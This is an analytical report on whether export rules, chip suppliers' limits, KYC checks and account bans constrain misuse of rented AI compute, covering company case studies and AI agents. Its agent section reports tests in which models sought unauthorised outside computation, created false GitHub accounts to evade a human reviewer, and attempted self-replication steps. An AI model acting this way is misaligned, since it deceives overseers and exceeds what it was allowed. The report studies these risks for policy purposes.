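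The larger doubt is whether BIS has the power to issue the new rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. A court could take that as evidence that existing law is not enough. BIS can reasonably defend the conditions a seller must meet before shipping a chip, because export regulations already define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use, and BIS has long restricted exports by end use. It has a weaker case for requiring a foreign operator to get permission to sell computing time on chips it already owns, since neither the chips nor their owner has changed.

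American law can apply to such an operator because BIS claims jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, including Nvidia's, which come mostly from factories in Taiwan. Foreign products with only a small share of American parts are normally exempt from export controls, but the new rule removes that exemption for servers containing covered chips when the parties know of a prohibited use. BIS still needs a country's cooperation to inspect a data centre there, so its most practical sanction is to stop further deliveries.

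### Nvidia's limit on its customers

Nvidia had begun to restrict its buyers before the rule appeared. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 7 November that Nvidia had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. One reaction was that this would "definitely hurt business". *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing* (UA.News) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia gave the instruction verbally and that it applied to future contracts. In the week of the government's rule, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that Nvidia would not sell to buyers that rent more than half their chips to Chinese companies. Nvidia did not respond to CNBC's request for comment.

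These reports differ on whether Nvidia counts revenue, services or chips, and the choice of measure can change the result. If Chinese customers rented 45% of a data centre's chips and paid one and a half times the usual price, they would provide 55% of its revenue.

A limit on a share also applies to different data centres than the government's limit on total capacity does. In the table, all the chips are H100s and one Chinese company does all the Chinese renting.

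| Data centre | New rule: over 12 million TPP? | 2023 rule, as BIS reads it: over 50%? | Nvidia's limit: over half the chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips, 4,900 rented to the Chinese company | Yes | No | No |
| 1,000 chips, 600 rented to the Chinese company | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 chips, 700 rented to the Chinese company | No | No | No |

The first data centre stays within Nvidia's limit while providing more than six times the capacity at which the government requires a licence. The limit therefore does little to restrict a big provider with a large Chinese customer, and mainly affects data centres built to serve China.

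Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that sellers became stricter after the government's rule, telling "neoclouds", the specialised chip-rental firms, to exclude Chinese customers entirely if they wanted more chips. Even the third data centre in the table would fail that condition. Sellers have good reason to demand more than the law requires, because checking that a data centre has no Chinese customers is easier than measuring how much computing power Chinese customers use across linked sites. The stricter condition harms small Chinese customers whose rentals remain lawful, and data centres that lose their business.

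### How a supplier's contract reaches the renter

Nvidia doesn't operate these data centres and usually has no contract with the companies that rent from them. Server makers and distributors often stand between Nvidia and the data centre. The supplier therefore has to require the condition of the data centre, which then has to write it into its own agreements with customers and resellers. Katten recommends clauses that prohibit use by restricted companies and resale to them, with rights to audit customers, suspend service and end the contract. It gives lenders similar advice, so a data centre that took on a forbidden customer might also default on its loans.

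A chip supplier's main sanction against a compute provider is to refuse to sell it more chips, which requires no court or finding of guilt. In May 2025, Commerce officials asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based provider suspected of diverting chips to China, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the following month. A supplier can also withdraw commercial benefits. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia requires partners to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system to keep their official partner status. This tracking could help show that a chip is still in the data centre that bought it, but the supplier would need the data centre's customer records to learn who was renting the chip.

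This power depends on the data centre wanting more chips from the same supplier. An operator satisfied with its existing hardware has much less to lose, and one that can buy from a competitor may switch. NDTV Profit cites a JPMorgan estimate that Nvidia now accounts for 39% of the agreements top AI developers have made for future computing, down from over 80% in 2023–2025. This suggests that large buyers increasingly have alternatives, though the evidence is indirect because these developers are not the neoclouds that serve Chinese firms. Operators would find it harder to escape the November rule by switching supplier, because it also covers comparable chips from AMD and others.

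A private limit can also change as quickly as it appeared. Nvidia reportedly warned buyers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose both sides to legal action, so its caution came at least partly from possible legislation. If that threat receded, Nvidia would have less commercial reason to keep the limit, because it earns money from every sale it permits. A data centre that Nvidia refuses also has no public criteria to consult and no obvious way to appeal.

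### Other countries' laws

European law mainly requires compute providers to keep their services secure. The NIS2 Directive requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage cybersecurity risks and give authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the developer, which must document its model and notify the European Commission if training exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. A company that only rents out the chips does not have to notify the Commission or check whether the customer has. Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 similarly require larger cloud providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents.

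China regulates providers more closely. Cloud and data-centre businesses need a telecommunications licence, must help the police and security services when the law requires it, and in practice ask customers to register under their real names. These rules help the state identify customers, but they serve network security and control of online content. They set no threshold above which a provider must report or refuse a training job.

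In Southeast Asia, the rules most relevant to AI chips still concern trade. Malaysia has required a permit since July 2025 to export or trans-ship high-performance American AI chips. Its government said in November 2026 that it was investigating whether companies had re-exported chips, and that it would not let others use the country to get around export controls. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia. A data centre that kept its chips in place and rented them to a Chinese company would commit neither offence. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. That would help officials notice missing chips, but they would need customer records to find out who was using the rest.

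## Do marketplaces constrain individuals, small groups and AI agents?

Individuals and small groups rarely rent enough chips to approach the thresholds for the American rule of November 2026 or the customer check that Egan and Heim proposed. Instead, they face the ordinary controls that come with an account: a sign-up form, a payment method, filters, and possible suspension by the provider.

In principle, these controls should work better on small customers than on anyone else. Someone with only a laptop has to buy access to the leading closed models from a platform that can read their requests. They have no data centre of their own and no foreign subsidiary that could open a second account. The provider also has little reason to protect them, because banning someone who pays a few hundred dollars a month costs it almost nothing, unlike turning away the Brazilian company.

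### Bans and what came before them

Providers ban such customers in large numbers. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned more than that in total, because the analysis covered only cases with enough detail to study. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and staff investigations. OpenAI counts networks of accounts instead, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) put the number at more than 40 since February 2024.

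Some leads come from other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud. OpenAI began investigating the group after a tip from WhatsApp. Messaging companies see the victims' side of a fraud, which model platforms usually don't.

These figures are not success rates, because nobody knows how many abusive customers the companies missed or how many banned ones came back under another name. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can't check most of them.

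The published cases show that serious harm often came before the ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who was already selling ransomware written with AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a single French-speaking hacktivist, someone who breaks into systems for political ends, who used Claude against European parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and stole between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party donors and applications from students, some of them minors. The hacktivist also built a search service on the dark web where anyone could look up people linked to the targeted movement.

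That campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that a customer's software sends with each request to show which account to bill. According to Anthropic, a thief can resell such a key, run computation at the victim's expense, and hide activity under the victim's name. A KYC check would not have helped, because it would have correctly identified the victim as the account holder. The platform had to notice that a legitimate customer's account was behaving strangely, and the hacktivist rotated between keys to blend in with their owners' traffic.

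Attackers can also move faster than investigators. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective, went from first access to bulk theft at one software company within hours. They used one stolen key for about three weeks and attacked other organisations during that time. One of them searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys using ten machines rented from Amazon, an order far too small to reach any compute threshold.

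OpenAI and Anthropic differ on how much AI adds to such attacks. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" without gaining new offensive capability. In a later report, Anthropic agreed that the techniques were familiar but concluded that lone operators had run campaigns that would have needed skilled teams a year earlier. If Anthropic is right, an individual's place in the low tier depends partly on which models they can access. A suspension would also be more valuable, because the person would lose much of the skill that made them dangerous.

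There is some evidence that providers can protect their best models. Anthropic found none of the reported misuse on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against cyberattacks, except for one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. The absence of known misuse is weaker evidence than these failed break-ins, because it relies on Anthropic's own search for misuse, which could have missed some.

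A ban also covers only one company's service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Losing one account may then delay them by only an afternoon.

### How little computation some harms need

Compute marketplaces would struggle to stop harms that take very little compute, even if every provider cooperated. In the RAND study *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) estimated what it would take to reproduce four kinds of campaign with open-weight models of under 30 billion parameters. The study based the size of each campaign on real events, measured how much work a chip does to produce a given piece of text, sound or image, and ran simulations over a range of assumptions.

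The last column of the table is a rough calculation from Puri's inputs. For text, it uses the rule of two operations per parameter per token. For images, it is the maximum number of operations that ten of Nvidia's older V100 chips could perform in 100 days.

| Campaign | What the model would produce | Rough computation |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails to a company's staff, based on a 2015 case that cost Ubiquiti over $46 million | 2,500–25,000 emails in 15–30 days | 10¹⁵ to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
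| Political posts by bots, based on a campaign about the Brexit referendum | 50,000–100,000 posts in 15–30 days | 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Fraudulent phone calls in a cloned voice | A spoken reply every 1–2 seconds | Up to 2 × 10¹² FLOP per reply, for the words alone |
| Fake nude images for blackmail, based on the 2019 DeepNude app | 75,000–150,000 images in 50–100 days | Less than 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP |

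At 40% utilisation, one H100 could generate all the political posts in the largest version of the second campaign in about 25 minutes, for less than a dollar at $2 per chip-hour. Utilisation is often lower when generating text, but even at a tenth of the speed the job would take about four hours. Puri raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for work the simulations left out, such as researching victims online, and still found that ten V100s would be enough for any of the campaigns. Such a cluster cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

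To test whether the threshold could be lowered, Puri estimated how much computation ordinary work takes. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold takes about 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and training an advertising recommendation system on a standard dataset takes 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is at least a million times higher than that training run. A threshold low enough to catch the bot campaign would also catch the advertising system, much of the protein research and countless similar jobs.

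The study's own figures cast doubt on Puri's stronger claim that every ordinary workload studied needs more compute than every campaign. Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-seat call centre takes only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP, less than the smallest bot campaign in the table. A low threshold would still give a regulator an unmanageable number of false alarms, even if only the larger workloads exceeded it.

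A more serious weakness is that the study shows that these campaigns are cheap to run but, as Puri acknowledges, not that small models would run them well. The past cases it uses also limit what it can show about AI, since the Ubiquiti thieves succeeded in 2015 without a language model. The simulated attacker already has the company email accounts needed for the fraud, and the original bot campaign used 13,000 Twitter accounts. Email providers, social networks and banks may therefore be better placed than compute providers to stop such campaigns.

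Compute limits may still restrain harms that grow with scale. Puri gives mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones as examples. A person who wants to analyse video from thousands of cameras around the clock needs far more hardware than one who wants to write 100,000 posts, and is more likely to have to rent it.

### Open-weight models on consumer hardware

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no account that a platform could suspend. No platform reads the requests, limits their rate or keeps a log for investigators. Ansari therefore treats local use as a gap in his platform controls and doesn't rate it separately.

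Memory is the main limit on running models locally. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter. Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely and can reduce this to about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a good gaming card. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits. Most people would have to rent that much memory, but a server with eight H100s has enough and would cost $16 an hour at the same price as before. At 40% utilisation, the server would take about a century to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

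Small models have improved quickly. Using test results for more than 5,000 open models, Puri found that the model size needed to average 35% on six tests of reasoning and knowledge fell about tenfold in a year. Developers may have tuned some models to these tests, so the scores could overstate their usefulness. Experiments with people are more informative, and Puri cites a 2025 study in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters wrote more persuasive political messages than a human comparison group. The British government's AI Security Institute also found in its testing that small open models trained to persuade could rival much larger ones at persuasion (*Frontier AI Trends Report*).

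Across a wider range of abilities, AISI estimates that the best open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The estimate includes models far too large for a home computer and is based on tests of models released up to October 2025. If the gap has stayed the same, the best open models of late 2026 can do roughly what the best closed models could in the first half of the year.

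Once people have downloaded an open model, the developer can't recall it or fix their copies if someone finds a new way around the safeguards. AISI found that cheap, basic techniques remove a model's trained refusals and that users can disable any added monitoring.

AISI nevertheless argues for strong safeguards on closed models, because they create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability but most attackers can't yet use it. On this view, a marketplace delays an individual by some months, which is useful if software firms spend the time fixing vulnerabilities. The delay is much less useful against fraud that a small model can already handle. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that used ChatGPT and an automated chatbot to defraud young men in Indonesia. A group like that could probably move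 to a local model without losing much.

For harder work, hosted models still seem worth the trouble of getting access. The hacktivist and the ShinyHunters affiliates could have downloaded an open model for free, but they stole access to Claude. This is the best sign that exclusion from a leading platform would hinder them, although the stolen keys also gave them free computation and let them act under someone else's name.

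### AI agents as customers

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) considers software that would earn money and pay for its own compute without a person in charge. Current agents depend on compute that a human operator obtains for them. While they do, the compute provider can identify and suspend that operator like any other customer.

An agent without an operator would have no date of birth, registered address or owner for a KYC check to record. To open an account that required these details, it would have to invent an identity, steal one or find a person to act for it. A court couldn't fine or imprison it, so the provider's power to close the account would matter more than usual. If the agent relied on a hosted model, the platform could stop it completely. If it ran an open-weight model on rented chips, each provider could shut down only the copies on its own machines.

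The proposed checks would probably miss an AI agent that rents compute, because it could run on a single server. A bank or payment company would be more likely to check its identity.

AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, tests some of the abilities an agent would need. Its 20 task families cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money and compute, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. AISI ran the tests in isolated environments, mostly with simulated versions of outside services. In 15 of the 20 families, the best of seven models succeeded at least once in ten attempts on more than half the tasks. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in nine families.

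Obtaining compute was among the models' strongest areas. They could navigate a provider's website and order a suitable machine. All of them failed the identity check, which suggests that KYC checks could be a real barrier to an agent even at small scale. But AISI expected later models to do much better on the identity check because image generators had improved since the test.

The latest AISI results are from summer 2025. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the success rate rose from under 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two leading models. AISI found that models still had trouble with the later stages of replication, which involve copying themselves to new machines and staying there, and found no evidence that models had tried to replicate spontaneously. These results are more than a year old and cover separate tasks in simplified settings, so they cannot establish whether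 a current model could complete the whole sequence.

More recent reviews are cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged in February that current systems could not combine the necessary abilities over long periods in the real world. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a June paper on finding public traces of uncontrolled AI, likewise assumes that fully autonomous replication needs further advances. In October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compared two studies that pointed to opposite conclusions and called the evidence speculative. Neither study had shown an agent overcoming a realistic series of obstacles to replicate without human help.

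There is no documented case of an AI agent buying compute on its own initiative and using it to keep itself running. The nearest incidents happened during tests. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes a model that AISI had accidentally given an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own systems. This was unauthorised use of someone else's computation, but the model was trying to finish the task, and nothing suggests it was trying to keep itself running.

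Another incident is more relevant to identity checks. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that in July 2026 AISI found agents acting outside their instructions in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. One agent created several false accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub to win approval for malicious code. When a human reviewer refused, it adopted a new identity and tried again. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, and it saw no clear indication that they would act this way outside testing. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluations only after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

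The GitHub incident shows that suspending one account may achieve little if the next one requires no proof of identity. GitHub accounts are free, though, so it doesn't show that an agent could get past a payment check. An agent might also avoid the market altogether. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) studies agents that spread by breaking into other people's machines, where only the owner can cut them off and may not know they are there.

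## Do marketplaces constrain companies and organised groups?

Companies can rent chips by the thousand, sign contracts through subsidiaries and take months to negotiate. Between 2024 and 2026, journalists and officials described four cases in which Chinese organisations used, or tried to use, American chips that they could not import. The public did not first learn of any of these cases from a provider's report.

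### Shenzhen University and Amazon

Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon Web Services account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. It bought the account through a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology, according to a public tender document from March 2024. Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld reported the deal in *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* (Reuters, August 2024), after reviewing more than 50 such documents. They found that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought restricted technology or cloud services, and that four of them named Amazon.

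The purchase was lawful because export rules did not cover cloud access. At $2 to $4 per chip-hour, the money would have paid for 7,000 to 14,000 chip-hours, or at most about 20 chips for a month, which is too small to trigger any proposed compute threshold. If Amazon had checked the identity of its direct customer, it would have found only Yunda, unless it also required Yunda to name its own customers.

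In a much larger tender, an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China sought to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each. At about 5,000 TPP per chip, those 4,000 chips total about 20 million TPP, well above the 12 million threshold at which the American rule of November 2026 requires a licence for foreign data centres. A computing centre in Hefei won the contract, but Reuters could not find out which cloud firm, if any, was involved.

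Amazon said it complied with the law. After Reuters asked for comment, it added notes to dozens of its Chinese-language posts saying that some services were unavailable in its China regions. Issues in Science and Technology points out that the Shenzhen purchase became known only because journalists combed through procurement documents.

### INF Tech in Jakarta

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises the Wall Street Journal investigation that revealed the deal in November 2025. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a US-based server maker reportedly part-owned by Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese company. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100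 million. According to the Journal's sources, Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer before Indosat bought the servers, which were in Jakarta by October 2025.

Lawyers considered the arrangement legal. Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received shipments, and INF Tech said it did no military research. Indosat's chief executive said that American and Chinese customers had to follow the same rules.

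A KYC check would have changed little here, because Indosat already knew who its customer was and had no duty to refuse it. Under the November 2026 rule, the same deal would need a licence, because at roughly 36,000 TPP per chip, the racks provide about seven times the threshold.

The deal's legality is also less certain under BIS's later reading of its 2023 rule. INF Tech might exceed the 50% limit if the 32 racks count as a separate data centre, but perhaps not if they are part of a larger site.

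### Megaspeed in Southeast Asia

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based provider, is alleged to have rented chips to Chinese customers, which may have been lawful, and to have sent chips to China, which would not have been. The company dates from 2023, when the Chinese gaming and cloud firm 7Road set up a unit in Singapore. A New York Times investigation of October 2025, summarised by Shilov in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, put Megaspeed's spending on Nvidia processors at roughly $2 billion. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

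Megaspeed sent chips to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, from which it allegedly served customers in China. Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, a Vietnamese summary of the investigation, notes that this was not necessarily illegal, but could have been if Megaspeed had shipped the chips on behalf of a Chinese company. Nvidia said it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no evidence of diversion to China. Reuters' *Megaspeed records uncover US$13bil in Nvidia deals involving Chinese firms* (2026) later suggested that Chinese customers were central to the business, based on 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 that covered equipment orders, customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans.

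The strongest public evidence of diversion is a system of 72 Blackwell chips that Bloomberg traced to a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the system, matched the serial numbers to a shipment it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte would not say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Huang left in August 2025. The system's link to Megaspeed therefore remains unproven.

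As contractual precautions, Gigabyte required written assurances against diversion and told customers not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed entities. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), it had also obtained every export permit it needed. If the serial numbers are right, the chips reached Shanghai despite these measures.

The American government suspected Megaspeed long before the press reports. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* quotes officials who say their own monitoring led them to open an investigation in 2024. They later inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Huang, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation.

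Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but deliveries may have continued. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary, received large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia argued that the Commerce Department had permitted shipments to Megaspeed. A no-sell list offers limited protection if it omits a customer's subsidiaries or allows exceptions that outsiders can't see.

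In late November 2026 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and several related companies. DayOne, a data-centre operator, then ended its dealings with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). DayOne could act quickly once the government had named the company, but the government did so about two years after the investigation began.

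### Moonshot's search for chips

Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, tried to rent Blackwell chips in Europe in 2026. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026) details a CNBC report based on four unnamed sources. One described discussions about clusters of 8,000 or more chips. Two said Moonshot mainly wanted to serve its models to users, while another knew of interest in training. None said Moonshot had signed a contract.

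The distinction between serving models and training them would be hard to enforce, because a cluster rented to answer users' questions could also train a large model. At 40% utilisation, 8,000 Blackwell chips would reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 16 days.

One source said that under one proposal, Moonshot would have paid 30% to 50% more up front than a non-Chinese customer. Providers and their lenders wanted protection in case a later law banned the arrangement. The threat of regulation had thus already made access more expensive but had not stopped the negotiations.

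In July, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Blackwell chips and was using them in Thailand, probably for training. UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe* reports instead that he said Moonshot had accessed the chips remotely. The difference matters legally because a Chinese company needed a licence to buy such chips abroad, while the rules on renting them were much less clear. Moonshot did not comment.

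Moonshot appears to have been short of computing power. Around the release of its Kimi K3 model in July, it suspended new subscriptions to keep capacity for existing users. Export controls may have contributed, but a surge in demand can cause the same problem even for a company with unrestricted access to chips. Chinese policy also plays a part. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says that Beijing has blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, whose export Washington now allows, to protect Chinese chipmakers.

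### Who found the cases

| Case | Computing power | How it came to light | Legal position at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | A100 and H100 access for about $28,000 | Press, from public tenders | Lawful | No reported penalty |
| INF Tech | 2,304 Blackwell chips | Press | Lawful according to lawyers; BIS's later reading could cast doubt on it | No reported penalty |
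| Megaspeed | About $2 billion of Nvidia chips | Government investigation, then press | Renting possibly lawful; diversion to China alleged to be illegal | Blacklisting and a criminal investigation |
| Moonshot | 8,000 or more Blackwell chips sought in Europe | Press; the White House made the claim about Thailand | Renting largely unregulated; an unlicensed purchase would be illegal | No reported contract in Europe |

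The providers had little reason to report business they considered lawful. The table can't show how often providers turn customers away, because refusals rarely make the news. It does show that well-funded companies could get restricted chips through ordinary commercial contracts, sometimes with the seller's full knowledge.

Criminal enforcement has focused on shipments of hardware. American officials say they have charged 17 people in six investigations of alleged semiconductor smuggling. These prosecutions could deter a provider from shipping servers to Shanghai, but would do little to deter one that kept them in Jakarta and rented them out.

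### Copying a model through false accounts

A company that can't rent enough chips may be able to train a model with less compute through distillation, which involves sending a competitor's model many requests and training its own model on the answers. Leading developers' terms prohibit customers from using the answers to build a competing model, though it is less clear when doing so breaks the law.

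In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a congressional committee. Kratsios later claimed that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3.

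Anthropic's totals average about 670 exchanges per account. Even Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests a minute, enough to send that many in under 15 minutes, so a rate limit on each account would hardly have slowed the copying. To see the pattern, the platform had to link thousands of accounts, for instance through shared internet addresses and payment details.

A chip-rental firm would probably not notice the next step, which is training a model on these exchanges. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model that uses 30 billion parameters at a time would need about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train on all of them once. That is about 4,000 H100 chip-hours, or $8,000 at $2 an hour. This excludes the cost of the capable model the developer would already need to have.

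Anthropic, the provider, made the discovery itself, unlike the providers in the rental cases. It could read the requests and had a commercial reason to look, because the customers were copying its product. These are still a company's claims about its competitors, and outsiders can't check the accounts. Even if the claims are accurate, 16 million exchanges had already taken place, and banning the accounts doesn't retrieve the answers.

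Some Chinese organisations used ordinary resellers instead. Baptista and colleagues found that Sichuan University had bought 40 million tokens for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud through a local company, although OpenAI does not support its own services in China. Anthropic told Reuters in 2024 that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could use Claude in countries it supported. In September 2025, it excluded companies more than half owned by entities in unsupported countries. To apply this rule, a platform has to know who owns a customer as well as where the customer's office is.

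### Why providers' records need to be pooled

Suppose a company rents chips from three providers and uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at each. Egan and Heim's scheme, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, would warn a provider once a customer reached half that amount. The company's total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would exceed the threshold, but none of the three providers would get a warning, even with accurate records.

According to Ansari, the main limitation of billing records is that they cover only a customer's dealings with one provider and leave out chips that the customer owns. A customer refused by one provider can also spread its work among others. Workload classifiers become less accurate when training is divided between providers.

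A pool would need the customer's identity and ultimate owner, the type of chip, the hours used and the dates, but not code or training data. Matching customers would be the hard part, because a company may appear under its own name at one provider, through a subsidiary at another and behind a reseller at a third. In the Shenzhen case, a pool that recorded only direct customers would have listed Yunda but not the university.

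According to Ansari, a game-theoretic study that RAND published in June 2025 also gives customer identity more weight than a compute threshold. The study argues that KYC checks depend on access to specialised measurements that reveal who a user is and what the user intends. It suggests that one sign of AI work is the proportion of a chip's instructions that are multiply-accumulate operations, the paired multiplications and additions on which neural networks rely. If RAND is right, lowering the threshold would be a poor substitute for better information about customers. But providers of bare-metal machines may be unable to take such measurements, and requiring them to do so would raise privacy objections that billing records mostly avoid.

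The relevant records can be scattered, as in the Megaspeed investigation, where officials and journalists had to assemble evidence from several countries. Shipping databases listed imports, Gigabyte had serial numbers, and Megaspeed's files contained customers' names. The Straits Times reports that Chinese central bank records also listed up to $270 million of AI equipment that companies linked to Huang had used to raise finance.

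Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia in November 2026 to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its know-your-customer (KYC) records so that officials could monitor how buyers used the chips.

A shared database could reveal a company's training plans to its rivals, because providers compete with one another and some compete with their customers. A public authority would therefore be a safer holder than an industry body. It would also have to expect false alarms, because a company that uses three providers may only want a backup or a lower price, and its total compute use could come from many unrelated jobs.

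### When a penalty deters a provider

Records help enforcement only if the expected penalty outweighs the profit from breaking the rule. A provider that cares only about money is deterred when:

probability of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose a foreign data centre operator could sign a $100 million contract with a restricted company without the required licence. The maximum civil fine for a deal of this size is twice the transaction's value, or $200 million if that value is the contract price. The operator's gain is the extra profit it expects over renting the chips to someone else.

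| Gain from the contract | Cost if caught | Probability of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million, if the chips would otherwise earn nothing and cost nothing extra to run | $200 million fine | Over 50% |
| $20 million | $200 million fine | Over 10% |
| $20 million | $20 million settlement | The fine alone cannot deter |
| $20 million | $20 million settlement, plus $300 million in profit lost because suppliers stop selling it chips | Over 6.25% |

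The last two rows show why a supplier's refusal to sell can matter more than a fine. A government that settles for a tenth of the maximum fine does not deter this provider, even if it catches every violation. If the provider also loses its supply of chips, a modest chance of detection is enough to deter it. The $300 million figure is an assumption and would be far lower for a company that planned to close after one contract.

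The government also can't collect more from a company than the company has. If a shell company holds $10 million that American courts can reach, a $200 million fine would bring in only $10 million, which cannot outweigh a $20 million gain that the owners have already moved elsewhere. The threat of prison could still deter its managers if they expect to live in or travel to a country that would arrest them.

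The calculation also depends on the conduct being illegal. Reuters found the Shenzhen purchase and the Wall Street Journal found INF Tech's, but both deals were lawful and carried no fine, so a higher chance of detection would not have discouraged either provider. The November 2026 rule could make a large difference for this group of customers by penalising rentals that were previously legal. Its effect will depend on whether providers expect BIS to find violations and whether courts uphold the rule.

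### Training without one large cluster

A company that wanted to avoid large providers altogether could divide training among many small clusters. In low-communication training, each cluster trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing a compressed summary of what that copy has learned.

The largest public training runs conducted over the internet remain small by frontier standards. INTELLECT-1, which the American start-up Prime Intellect completed in late 2024, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B, described in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Its developers called it the largest run of its type.

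The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025. That is roughly a thousand times the computation used to train Covenant-72B. A decentralised run would need about 21 times Covenant-72B's computation to reach the European threshold.

Computation grew eightfold in the 16 months between the two decentralised runs. At that rate, the 21-fold increase needed to reach the threshold would take about two years. However, two runs are a weak basis for a forecast, and larger projects need many more chips as well as better methods. Passing a fixed legal threshold also would not mean catching up with frontier developers, who are increasing their own computation.

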